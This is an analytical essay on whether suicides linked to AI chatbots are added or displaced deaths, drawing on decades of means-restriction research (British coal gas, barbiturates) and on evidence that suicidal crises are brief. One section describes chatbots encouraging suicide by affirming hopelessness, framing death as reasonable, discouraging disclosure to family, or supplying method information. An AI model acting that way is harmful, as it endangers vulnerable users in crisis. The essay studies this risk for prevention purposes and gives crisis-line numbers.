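# Do chatbots add self-harm, or displace self-harm that would have happened anyway?

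## Whether harm is added or would have happened anyway

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency service elsewhere.

Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that answer in ordinary language and can keep up a conversation for weeks or months. Families, courts and reporters have linked a number of suicides to such conversations. The chatbot may have added a death that would not otherwise have happened, or the person might have died anyway, by another method, in another place, at another time or after a different trigger. For decades, suicide researchers have argued over the same question about household gas, medicines, bridges, news reports and television drama.

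Whether harm is additional or displaced depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the exposure being studied. Self-harm or suicide is additional if it would not have happened without the exposure, and displaced if it would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single person, who either had the conversation or did not, so researchers use a comparison group instead. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this works only if the exposed and unexposed groups would on average have had the same outcomes under the same conditions. People who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot probably differ from those who don't in ways that affect their risk.

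Whether a death counts as added or displaced also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose a man dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages him. He might have died even if chatbots had never existed, but lived if this one had urged him to call a crisis line. In that case, his death is displaced compared with a world without chatbots, but added compared with a safer chatbot. A regulator deciding whether to ban the product and a court deciding whether its maker designed it badly could reach different conclusions about his death and both be right, because the regulator would use the first comparison and the court the second.

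### Four ways harm can be displaced

When a method becomes unavailable, some people may turn to a different one, which researchers call method substitution. When a barrier goes up at one place, some people may go to another. A death can also happen earlier or later than it otherwise would have, with no change in the total over a long enough period. Chatbots also raise the possibility of source substitution, in which a person gets the same information or encouragement from a search engine, a forum or an acquaintance instead.

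Shifts of method and place show up in mortality statistics. If deaths by a restricted method fall by 60 a year and deaths by all other methods rise by 15, the offset share is 15 divided by 60, or 25%, and 45 fewer people die each year. This holds only if deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed the same, which is seldom certain. Source substitution doesn't show up in these statistics, because a death certificate gives the cause of death, not where the person had been reading or who had been encouraging them.

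### Counting linked, additional and prevented deaths

Let L be the number of deaths that people link to a chatbot over some period. Of these, A are additional and D are displaced, so L = A + D. L leaves out the P people who would have died without the chatbot and are alive because of it. The D deaths would have happened with or without the chatbot, so its net effect on the number of deaths is A − P.

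Suppose 100 deaths are linked to a chatbot (L = 100). Of these, 20 are additional (A = 20) and 80 would have happened anyway (D = 80), and the chatbot also prevents 50 other deaths (P = 50). Without the chatbot, 130 people would have died, so it lowers the number of deaths by 30. The 20 deaths are still additional, because the 50 people it saved are different people. If L stays at 100 but A is 60 and P is 10, the chatbot raises the number of deaths by 50. L alone therefore doesn't determine whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of deaths, or by how much. At most, L sets an upper limit on A, and only if every additional death is identified, which won't happen when nobody checks the person's conversations.

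D can be large even if chatbots do no harm. Suicide has a base rate, which is how often it occurs in a group regardless of chatbot use. Judging by OpenAI's figures, many people talk about suicide with ChatGPT every week. Some of them would die by suicide even without ChatGPT, but they still leave a chat history.

Epidemiologists have long used this kind of classification. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* takes it from a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins, who sorted people into those who fall ill with or without an exposure, those who fall ill only if exposed, those who fall ill only if unexposed, and those who stay well either way. The first three types correspond to D, A and P. Greenland and Robins assigned the types by each person's state at the end of a fixed observation period, so whether an earlier death counts as added depends on when the period ends. Suppose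 a woman who would have died in November without a chatbot dies in March after using one. A study that ends in June would count her death as added, while one that ends in December would count it as displaced. *Redundant causation* separates the excess effect, which is the number of cases an exposure has added by the end of the period, from the etiologic effect, which is the exposure's contribution to a case when it occurred. By the etiologic measure, the chatbot contributed to the March death in both studies. She also lost eight months of life, which a count of deaths in December would miss.

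### Brief crises and preferred methods

Means restriction is making a method of suicide harder to reach or less dangerous across a whole population, as Britain did when it changed to a non-toxic household gas. The standing objection is that if one method is unavailable, another will replace it, which Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011) call the substitution hypothesis in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*. Defenders of restriction reply that suicidal crises are often brief, so a person delayed by an hour or a day may no longer want to die. They add that many people have one particular method in mind and do not immediately turn to another if they lose access to it. Daigle, in *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, drew on both points and concluded that any shift to other methods would be partial and would happen over a longer term. If that is right, a study with a short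 follow-up could miss the shift.

Much of the evidence on brief crises comes from asking survivors. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode, and 74.4% said they acted within ten minutes of deciding. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found that the whole process took a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide.

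Memory is unreliable here, and Deisenhammer and colleagues warned that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, asked people in real time instead. For 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts rated their desire and their intent to kill themselves on their phones, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for 20 hours. The estimates depended heavily on the spacing of the questions, with a spell of severe desire lasting 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced ratings alone and 1.4 hours based on the closely spaced ones. Participants answered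 39% of the prompts on average, and the missed ones may well include some of the worst moments. The study also tracked thoughts, and most spells of suicidal thinking do not lead to an attempt.

The main challenge comes from Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014), who argue in *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior* that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive" because it is too frightening and physically distressing to undertake without forethought. They found only a small association between an impulsive temperament and suicidal behaviour, and they argue that researchers have not managed to measure how impulsive an attempt is, partly because planning can come and go in episodes. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior* (2023) reports that around half of people who attempt suicide later deny having thought about it or planned it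 beforehand. But when Bagge, Littlefield and Lee studied 212 patients at a trauma hospital, they got quite different shares of "impulsive" attempts depending on whether they looked at contemplation, planning or the decision to act. People interviewed for *Representing suicide* described their attempts as the end of a long process that took planning.

Another limitation is that everyone in these studies survived. MSRC's *What Role Does Impulsivity Play in Suicide?*, an account of the Anestis review from a US military research consortium, reports that attempts with less forethought tended to be less lethal. If so, studies of survivors would make crises look shorter than they were for people who died. The Innsbruck results fit this, as patients whose crisis had lasted longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (17.2 against 13.1). A study in Houston, Texas, looked at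 people more like those who die. Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 after nearly lethal attempts, and only 24% had acted within five minutes of deciding. That is far below the Innsbruck figure, although the cut-off was also tighter. But sudden attempts were about as common among those with severe injuries (28%) as among those with milder ones (23%), which counts against the idea that quick decisions lead mainly to minor harm.

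The two sides are partly describing different things, because a person's risk can last for years but peak for only an hour. In *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, two thirds of the young people with suicidal thoughts had had them for more than a year. Whether a death would have happened anyway depends on whether someone who got through one peak would have died in a later one. The best available evidence comes from following people who survived an attempt. Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* summarises a review of 90 studies of people who received medical care after an attempt. About 7% eventually died by suicide, 23% made another attempt that they survived, and 70% made no further attempt. The 7% figure is far above the risk in the general population, but far below what one would expect if surviving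 an attempt usually only postponed suicide. These studies leave out a large group, because most people who die by suicide in the United States had made no earlier attempt.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues, in *Stability in the choice of method*, asked 130 patients about the period before their attempt. Of these, 63.1% had only one method in mind throughout, while 26.9% used a different method from the one they first intended. In Houston, 109 of the 149 people who answered the question had considered no other method. Repeat episodes provide less firm evidence for the same premise. Daly, Griffin and colleagues (2020), in *Repeat Self-Harm Following Hospital-Presenting Intentional Drug Overdose among Young People*, used an Irish national registry and found that 82.3% of the 2,136 young people who harmed themselves again within a year used the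 same method, though they cite other work in which about a third switched. In all these studies, the researchers did not create or measure any obstacle to using a method. Someone may repeat a method because it is available, and someone who considered only one method might still have thought of another if the first had been blocked.

Comparing places comes closer to showing whether harm would have happened anyway. Sarchiapone and colleagues describe a study by Marzuk and colleagues of New York City's five counties. Suicide rates were similar for methods that were equally accessible in all five, and the differences between counties came from methods that were easier to reach in some than in others. If people had simply switched methods, counties with less access to one method should have had more deaths by the others.

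Even if both premises hold, a restriction can save fewer lives than hoped. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* says the effect of substitution depends on how lethal the restricted method is, how lethal the person's alternative is, and how strong the intent is. Many people survive because they shift to something less dangerous. But Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives* warns that restricting a method few people die from could raise the overall suicide rate if it pushed people towards a more dangerous one.

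### Why a chatbot is not a "means"

A chatbot doesn't give anyone physical access to a means of suicide. *An analysis of secular trends in method-specific suicides in Japan, 1950–1975* names two influences on the choice of method, physical availability and sociocultural acceptability (how far a person's culture permits or forbids the method). Means restriction reduces availability, while a chatbot can affect acceptability and what a person knows. The evidence from restricting access to gas and bridges therefore applies only partly to chatbots, and how much of it applies depends on which of three things the chatbot does.

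A chatbot could add harm by supplying information about methods. Sarchiapone and colleagues note that media can raise the "cognitive" availability of a method, so that more people know of it and think of it. The nearest precedents are episodes in which word of a new method spread and deaths by it rose. Researchers then had to find out whether deaths by other methods fell by as much. The strongest argument against added harm here is source substitution, since people could find much of what a chatbot might disclose by searching online. Means restriction lends some support to the view that chatbots add harm, because a small delay can matter if crises are short. But a barrier is still there in the next crisis, whereas a delay in finding information no longer helps once the person has learned it.

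A chatbot can encourage or normalise suicide by agreeing that a person's situation is hopeless, treating death as a reasonable answer or discouraging them from telling their family. The relevant evidence is on contagion, the rise in suicidal behaviour that can follow news coverage, fiction or the death of a peer. A chatbot differs, however, from a newspaper story, which is the same for every reader and ends. It responds to one person, remembers what they said and continues for as long as they do. That might make its influence stronger, but studies of newspapers cannot establish this.

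A chatbot can also support people and refer them to help, which is where P comes from. Precedents include crisis lines and published accounts of people who came through a crisis. The Innsbruck interviews suggest this route should be taken seriously. Of the 82 patients, 68 were alone when they first thought of suicide, yet 63 were in contact with somebody before the attempt, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relatives or friends. Professionals were rarely involved. A chatbot is available during that time. Because crises are brief, a good reply may prevent a death, but there is also little time for anyone to undo the effect of a bad one.

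### Rates, ratios and outcomes

Researchers usually compare rates rather than raw counts. If 200 people die by suicide in a year in a population of 2 million, the rate is 10 per 100,000. If 160 die in the year after some change, the rate is 8. The incidence rate ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, in this case 0.8, which means the rate fell by 20%. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

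Counts also vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If deaths fall from 200 to 160, the ratio is 0.8 and the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.98, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although something else may have changed in the same year. If deaths fall from 20 to 16, the ratio is still 0.8, but the interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.54, so deaths might have more than halved or risen by half. Such a result is weak evidence for any conclusion, including that there was no effect. Results like this are common in this field because suicide is rare. A study that followed 10,000 Americans for a year would record roughly one suicide on average.

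Many studies count self-harm or suicide attempts, which are more frequent than suicides. Self-harm covers deliberate self-injury and self-poisoning, whether or not the person meant to die. A suicide attempt is non-fatal self-harm with at least some intent to die, and Deisenhammer and colleagues cite an estimate that attempts outnumber suicides by 10 to 25 times. One of these outcomes can change without the others. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, means restriction saves lives by making attempts less lethal, without necessarily reducing their number. Each outcome therefore has its own A, D and P. A chatbot that gave out dangerous information could increase deaths without changing the number of attempts, and one that comforted people could reduce self-harm with no detectable change in deaths.

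## Coal gas in Britain and other countries

Until the 1960s, most British homes used coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. Kensington & Chelsea Borough's medical officer of health cited an analysis of 27,150 suicides in England and Wales from 1960 to 1964, in which 42.3% of men's suicides and 45.0% of women's involved this gas.

The carbon monoxide content of the gas fell in stages. From the late 1950s, gas works adopted processes that produced less of it, and natural gas, which contains practically none, later replaced manufactured gas district by district. The industry wanted cheaper fuel and wasn't trying to prevent suicide, so researchers treat the episode as a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons that exposes some people and not others. The experiment is imperfect because almost every household eventually got the new gas, leaving no large group on the old supply to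 show how suicide rates would otherwise have moved. Researchers mostly had to compare earlier years with later ones, or one country with another.

### England and Wales

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, analysed suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 in England and Wales and in Scotland. Gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group while the carbon monoxide content of the gas also fell. Kreitman considered other explanations, including a new edition of the international classification of causes of death. Introduced during the period, it changed how officials recorded deaths of uncertain intent, which could have lowered the number of recorded suicides. He also examined accident deaths, the characteristics of people who died by gas, and the use of gas in non-fatal self-harm. He concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely, and that neither better psychiatric services nor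 voluntary agencies could have produced such changes.

Later authors often say that no substitution occurred. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a 30% decline in British suicide rates with no compensating increase in other methods. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* (Lin and Lu, 2011) credits Kreitman with the same finding. But Kreitman reported that suicide by other methods had generally increased, "markedly so in some groups", and that in certain age and sex groups the increase seemed to compensate for the fall in gas suicides.

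The increase in suicides by other methods was still much smaller than the fall in gas suicides. *Aspects of the Epidemiology of Suicide in England and Wales* (Ashford and Lawrence, 1976) examined more than 160 local authorities from 1961 to 1971. Suicide rates peaked in 1963 and then declined steadily, and the fall in gas suicides accounted for almost all of the decline. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that national suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. That means about 2,300 fewer gas suicides and about 300 more by other methods, an offset share of 13%.

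Comparing other years gives a very different offset share. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, a review of research on access to means of suicide and homicide, quotes Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977. Between those years, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, an offset share of 48%. Part of that rise was due to population growth.

| Year | Gas suicides | Other methods | All suicides |
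|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,300 | about 3,400 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | about 3,700 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

The two answers differ because more than half of the rise in suicides by other methods came between 1958 and 1963, when gas suicides fell by only about 300. Over the next 12 years, gas suicides fell by about 2,300 and suicides by other methods rose by only about 300. If people who could no longer use gas had been turning to other methods, most of the rise should have come in the second period. The early rise therefore probably had another cause, and 48% is probably too high. But 13% could be too low, because suicide peaked in 1963. If deaths by other methods were unusually high that year and would otherwise have fallen, the small rise afterwards could understate how many people switched methods.

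The same counts are evidence against time displacement, in which deaths are only delayed. If the new gas had delayed suicides by a few months or years, the total should have climbed back as those deaths occurred. It rose by about 250 between 1975 and 1977 but was still more than 1,300 below its 1958 level.

Earlier, gas had the opposite effect. According to *Suicide epidemics*, gas suicides among men in England and Wales rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, while male suicides by all other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. Even if that entire fall of 0.9 came from men using gas instead, it would account for only 12% of the 7.4 rise in gas suicides. By that reckoning, most of the gas suicides were additional. However, the Depression may have raised suicide by every method, which would have hidden some of the switching to gas.

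The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew were also answering critics of crime prevention, who said that a thief stopped by car alarms would mug people instead. Criminologists call this displacement. Clarke and Mayhew thought suicide was a hard test for prevention, because people who kill themselves usually have stronger motives than people who steal. If removing one opportunity lowered the total number of suicides, they reasoned, removing opportunities would probably reduce most crime too. They concluded that suicide is an intentional act, chosen when moral restraints are weak and a means is available that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. On this view, opportunity affects whether a death happens as well as how. The figures for England and Wales fit that view well, but those for several other countries seemed not to.

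### Scotland, the Netherlands and elsewhere

Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, collected before-and-after figures from studies of gas in 14 countries. In their figures for England and Wales, gas suicides fell from 10.40 to 1.75 per 100,000, a drop of 8.65, and suicides by all methods fell from 24.15 to 16.15. Subtracting gas from the total shows that suicides by other methods rose from 13.75 to 14.40, or by 0.65. That rise offset about 8% of the fall in gas suicides (0.65 / 8.65).

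The listed rates for England and Wales are too high. The 1963 rate of 24.15 per 100,000, with 5,714 suicides, implies a population of under 24 million, about half the real one. The figures look like male and female rates added together, so the true rates would be roughly half as large. Halving all of them doesn't change the offset share.

The same steps give very different results elsewhere. Rates in the table are per 100,000, and the rate for other methods is the total rate minus the gas rate.

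| Place and period | Gas | All methods | Other methods | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 (rates probably doubled) | 10.40 to 1.75 | 24.15 to 16.15 | 13.75 to 14.40 | 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 to 0.21 | 9.10 to 8.16 | 4.89 to 7.95 | 77% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 1.40 to 0.04 | 6.56 to 8.62 | 5.16 to 8.58 | about 250% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 2.24 to 0.07 | 19.40 to 21.70 | 17.16 to 21.63 | 206% |
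| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 0.70 to 0.09 | 15.75 to 21.07 | 15.05 to 20.98 | 972% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 3.60 to 1.72 | 22.61 to 18.56 | 19.01 to 16.84 | −115% |

Substitution alone cannot make suicides by other methods rise by more than gas suicides fall, because each person who would have died by gas can die by at most one other method. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 1.36 per 100,000 and suicides by other methods rose by 3.42. Even if everyone switched, 2.06 of that rise, or 60%, must have had another cause. In West Germany, the same calculation leaves just over half of the rise unexplained. Substitution might account for all of the rest of the rise or none of it. In Switzerland, suicides by other methods fell by more than gas suicides did, and safer gas can hardly explain that larger fall.

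We can learn very little from the offset share in countries where few people had used gas for suicide. If suicide by other methods had risen by 10% for unrelated reasons and nobody had switched methods, the falls in gas suicide that actually occurred would give an offset share of 12% in Scotland, 16% in England and Wales, 79% in West Germany and 247% in Belgium. Gas accounted for only 4% of Belgian suicides at the start, so even a small change in the other 96% outweighs any effect of the gas.

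The 8% estimate for England and Wales is based on the assumption that suicide by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If it would have fallen by a fifth, deaths by other methods offset 39% of the fall in gas suicides. In Scotland, the offset share drops from 77% to 28% if suicide by other methods would have risen by 40% anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore understate or overstate substitution.

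Scotland is the most puzzling case, because gas made up about as large a share of suicides there as in England and Wales. In *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, Crombie examined why the Scottish suicide rate, which had been lower than the rate in England and Wales, was higher from 1970. Neither the frequency of gas suicide nor its decline explained the change. It came from people over 45, whose suicide rates fell by different amounts in the two places. Male suicide then rose faster in Scotland during the 1970s. Scots may have switched methods more often, or suicide may have been rising in Scotland for other reasons.

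Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, tried to separate these explanations for Scotland and the Netherlands by looking at which methods had increased. They counted a rise in poisoning by solids or liquids as evidence of substitution, apparently because people who lost one form of poisoning would probably turn to another. They counted a rise across all other methods as evidence of coincidence, because a general increase in suicide would raise them all. They concluded that suicide had been rising in both countries anyway and that this had masked the benefit of safer gas, but accepted that their evidence did not refute substitution. Poisonings would also rise if doctors prescribed more medicines, which weakens the test.

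Unemployment is another possible cause of the rise in other methods. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that British suicide fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to Britain's earlier experience. They suggested that safer gas explained the anomaly. With gas suicides excluded, suicide and unemployment rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980 (1 would be a perfect match). If unemployment was a cause, some of the people who died by other methods were responding to economic hardship and had not switched from gas. But any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate strongly, and a switch from gas to other methods would also have raised non-gas suicides in those years. The correlation was lower, at 0.70, for 1964 to 1974, when most of the gas supply changed. Kreitman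 and Platt thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect.

A better test is whether suicide by other methods rose faster when gas suicide fell. Lester and Abe did this test for Japan, where the before-and-after figures give an offset share of about 730%. Suicide by other methods was already rising quickly from 1969 to 1975. From 1975 to 1982, as the supply of toxic gas shrank, it rose only a quarter as fast. Lester considers it clear that no substitution took place, since substitution would have made the rise faster. That conclusion is too strong, because the rise might have slowed even more without substitution. But the slowdown shows that the 730% figure is meaningless as a measure of substitution.

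Using regression, Lester found substitution in the Netherlands, but he and Hodgson found none in Scotland. The offset shares alone would not have shown this difference, because both countries had large increases in suicides by other methods.

Some English cities switched to less toxic gas before others, which could in principle provide a better comparison. Lester compared cities and found no significant effect of safer gas or suicide prevention centres on suicide rates. But he had few cities, and even those with the least toxic gas still had high levels of carbon monoxide in it at the end of the study, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. Hassall and Trethowan's figures for Birmingham, which Lim and colleagues include, are closer to the national pattern. Gas suicides there fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, and all suicides fell from 144 in 1963 to 64 in 1970, so suicides by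 other methods stayed at roughly the same level, between 50 and 60 a year.

### Women, younger men and older men

Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, reanalysed the data for England and Wales from 1950 to 1975, calculating suicide rates for each method separately by age and sex. According to Lin and Lu, they criticised earlier analyses for not examining trends in individual methods or differences by sex and age.

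Gas suicides fell among men and women of all ages. Among women and younger men, a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall, while suicides by other methods did not immediately increase. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell. Total suicides fell most sharply in this group.

These results make the national offset share harder to interpret. Suicides by unrelated methods also fell among older men, so something besides the gas was probably lowering their suicide rate. That decline could hide switching by other people in the national total. Suppose gas suicides fall by 100 in each of two groups. In the first, 40 people switch and die by another method. In the second, nobody switches, but deaths by other methods fall by 25 for unrelated reasons. Across both groups, gas suicides fall by 200 and other suicides rise by 15, an offset share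 of about 8%, even though 40 of the 200 people, or 20%, switched methods and died. The share who switched in England and Wales could therefore be well above 8%, although the small rise in other methods after 1963 makes it unlikely that most people did.

The rise in overdoses need not mean that people who would have used gas took medicines instead. Doctors were prescribing more psychiatric medicines, and overdose deaths might have risen even if the gas had stayed the same. But access to medicines doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because overdoses rose only modestly among older men, even though doctors prescribed the sedatives and antidepressants involved to them more often than to younger men. Gunnell and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have an alternative they find acceptable. That would explain why having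 medicines in the house led to more overdoses in some groups than in others. Fewer older men may also have been suicidal, which would have limited their suicides by all methods, including overdose.

Studies in other countries also found that particular groups switched methods. In the United States, Lester found that men may have switched to another gas-related method as household gas became safer, while women apparently did not. Lin and Lu list a similar result for Australian men. In the six substitution studies they tabulate, which also cover guns and vehicle emissions, people tended to switch between similar methods. Lin and Lu chose these studies because they had found substitution, so the table cannot show how common substitution is.

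### Coincidence or substitution

Researchers still disagree about why suicide by other methods rose. Lim and colleagues call the increases coincidental. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, conclude that making household gas and vehicle exhaust safer reduced suicides by those methods, but they also report evidence that some people used other methods instead.

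Steeg and colleagues reviewed 20 systematic reviews and had no new data on household gas. For gas they relied mainly on Lim and colleagues, whose review covered the most studies and rated well for quality. Lim and colleagues calculated an incidence rate ratio for suicide by other methods in each country, usually comparing the year before the gas changed with a year about a decade after. The rate rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. Steeg and colleagues take this as evidence of substitution after the gas changed, although elsewhere in the paper they note that Lim and colleagues found no overall evidence of substitution across gas, pesticides and medicines.

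The count of eight is weaker evidence than it appears. It includes England and Wales separately, although they share one set of figures. Their ratio also depends on the source. Lim and colleagues give 1.28, a 28% rise, based on Clarke and Mayhew's 1989 paper, but the rates they list from Kreitman's study imply a rise of only 5%. In Northern Ireland, one of the three places without a clear change, the ratio was 1.24 with an interval from 0.82 to 1.89, which is compatible with anything from a fall of 18% to a rise of 89%. More importantly, a ratio above 1 shows only that suicide by other methods increased. The Dutch ratio of 1.66 is the highest, but most of that increase cannot have been substitution.

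Lim and colleagues rest their case partly on a regression across 29 restrictions on gas, medicines and pesticides, in which larger falls in suicide by the restricted method were not associated with larger rises in suicide by other methods. This combined result could still hide substitution after one kind of restriction. They also point out that psychiatric medicines and other means were becoming easier to obtain as coal gas disappeared, and that increases in suicide by other methods were concentrated between 1960 and 1975. But many countries changed their gas supply in those same years, so the timing fits both a general rise in suicide and people switching from gas to other methods.

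So "coincidental" is too strong a word for the whole increase, particularly given the overdoses among women and younger men in England and Wales. Full substitution is even harder to defend there, because it would mean that suicide by other methods would otherwise have fallen by more than half between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. Nothing in the record suggests so large a fall. Most of the gas suicides that stopped in England and Wales were therefore probably additional. The figures for the Netherlands, West Germany and Belgium cannot support an estimate in either direction.

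A more reliable estimate would need to project the earlier trend in each method and compare it with what happened next. The standard design for this is an interrupted time series, but only four of the 62 studies that Lim and colleagues reviewed used one, and all four were about medicines.

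## Barbiturates, other medicines and pesticides

None of those four studies dealt with barbiturates, which are sedatives and sleeping pills that doctors prescribed widely in the mid-twentieth century. When governments made barbiturates harder to get, researchers again mostly compared earlier years with later ones. But a prescribing law takes effect on one date, while converting a gas supply took about a decade, so for medicines and pesticides Lim and colleagues could compare the year before the change with one about five years after it. This leaves less time for unrelated changes to build up. Their incidence rate ratios for four countries, with 95% intervals, follow.

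| Country and year | What changed | Suicide by the restricted drugs | Suicide by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1967 | Smaller prescriptions | 0.72 (0.65 to 0.80), all drugs | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.14) |
| Japan, 1961 | Prescription required | 0.22 (0.21 to 0.23) | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.88) |
| Sweden, 1985 | Withdrawn, except for epilepsy | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.29) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.94) |
| Denmark, 1986 | Prescribing restricted | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.50) | about 0.90 |

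Suicide by other methods did not rise in any of the four countries. This is evidence against substitution, but as with household gas, its strength depends on how common the restricted method was and on earlier trends.

### Australia's rise and fall

In July 1967, Australia limited the number of barbiturate tablets per prescription and stopped repeat prescriptions. In Lim and colleagues' figures, drug suicides fell by 2.79 per 100,000, from 10.1 in 1966 to 7.31 in 1970. All suicides fell from 15.19 to 12.38. Suicides by other methods therefore went from 5.09 to 5.07, which gives an offset share of about −1%.

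Drugs accounted for so many Australian suicides that large-scale switching to other methods would have been hard to miss. If deaths by other methods had offset the whole fall in drug suicides, their rate would have risen to 7.88 per 100,000, a ratio of 1.55. The upper limit of the interval is 1.14, which would mean a rise of 0.71 per 100,000, so the data don't rule out an offset of up to about 26% of the fall.

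Lim and colleagues' drug suicide rate of 10.1 per 100,000 for 1966 looks too high. *Deaths by suicide over time*, from the Australian government's health statistics agency (AIHW), puts the peak rate of suicide by poisons other than gas at 8.2 for men, in 1963, and 8.4 for women, in 1967, so the rate for both sexes together can hardly have been that high. The figure may include deaths that were not suicides, or use a different population. If the total is right and drug suicides really fell by less than 2.79, suicides by other methods must have fallen too. There would still be no sign of people switching methods, but something besides the law would have been lowering the suicide rate.

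Household gas was also becoming safer in Australia during the 1960s, and a fall in gas suicides could have cancelled out a rise in another method. *Suicide in Australia* (Henley and Harrison, 2020) reports that less dangerous drugs began to replace barbiturates at about the time of the law. Some of the fall in drug suicides might have happened without the law.

Australia also provides evidence on increased access, which is closer to the arrival of a new exposure such as chatbots. In 1960, a national scheme that subsidises medicines made barbiturates easier to get. For most of the first half of the 20th century, about 2 women per 100,000 died by suicide each year using poisons other than gas. By 1967 that rate was four times as high, and the men's rate had more than doubled. AIHW found no compensating fall in other methods.

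Women's total suicide rate also rose, from about 5 per 100,000 for most of the century to 13 in 1965, according to Henley and Harrison. If sedatives had only replaced other methods, the total would have stayed near 5. Oliver and Hetzel (1972), as summarised in the *Oxford Textbook of Suicidology and Suicide Prevention*, found that drug suicides accounted for the whole increase in Australia's suicide rate. They concluded that some of these people would not have died if the drugs had been harder to get.

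This conclusion is uncertain because Australia's suicide rate was already rising in the 1950s, before the subsidy. Gas suicides also rose substantially between about 1950 and the early 1960s, which suggests that people had more reasons to be suicidal or easier access to more than one method. In either case, some people could have switched from older methods to sedatives without a visible fall in suicides by those older methods.

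A comparison with the United States is harder to interpret. Ma, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of suicide rates in the USA and Australia*, found no similar rise among American women, although regulations made barbiturates about as available there as in Australia in the 1950s and 1960s. Legal availability was therefore not enough to cause a rise this large. But the United States first restricted barbiturate prescriptions federally in 1951, and Ma and colleagues suggest that Australia's subsidy scheme made prescription medicines in general easier to get. If so, the comparison supports the view that easier access added deaths in Australia.

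The later fall strengthens that view. Women's suicide rate had fallen below 7 by 1979, and their rate of suicide by poisoning returned to its earlier level in the 1980s. Any other explanation for the rise needs a cause that appeared around when barbiturates became cheap and faded around when they became scarce. *Cohort Analysis of Suicide Rates in Australia* (1983) compared people born in successive periods and found that their suicide rates did not rise as consistently as in Canada and the United States. It attributed the main differences to the restrictions on sedatives. Most of the extra drug suicides in Australia in the 1960s were probably additional, although the share is uncertain.

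### Japan, Sweden and Denmark

Japan's ratio of 0.22 overstates the effect of its law. Until February 1961, people could buy barbiturates there without a prescription. According to the *Oxford Textbook of Suicidology and Suicide Prevention*, suicide by sedatives had already peaked in 1958, at 7.05 per 100,000 (the book prints "per 1,000,000", evidently a misprint). By 1960 the rate had fallen by about a fifth, to 5.6. At that pace it would have halved by 1966 without the law. The actual fall was 78%, so the law may account for only the other 28 percentage points. This is a rough projection from two points, but it fits the textbook's description of a decline that quickened a little after the law.

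Suicide by other methods had been falling in Japan since 1955 and continued to fall until 1965. This shows only that any switching to those methods was smaller than the general decline, though the textbook treats it as evidence that nobody switched.

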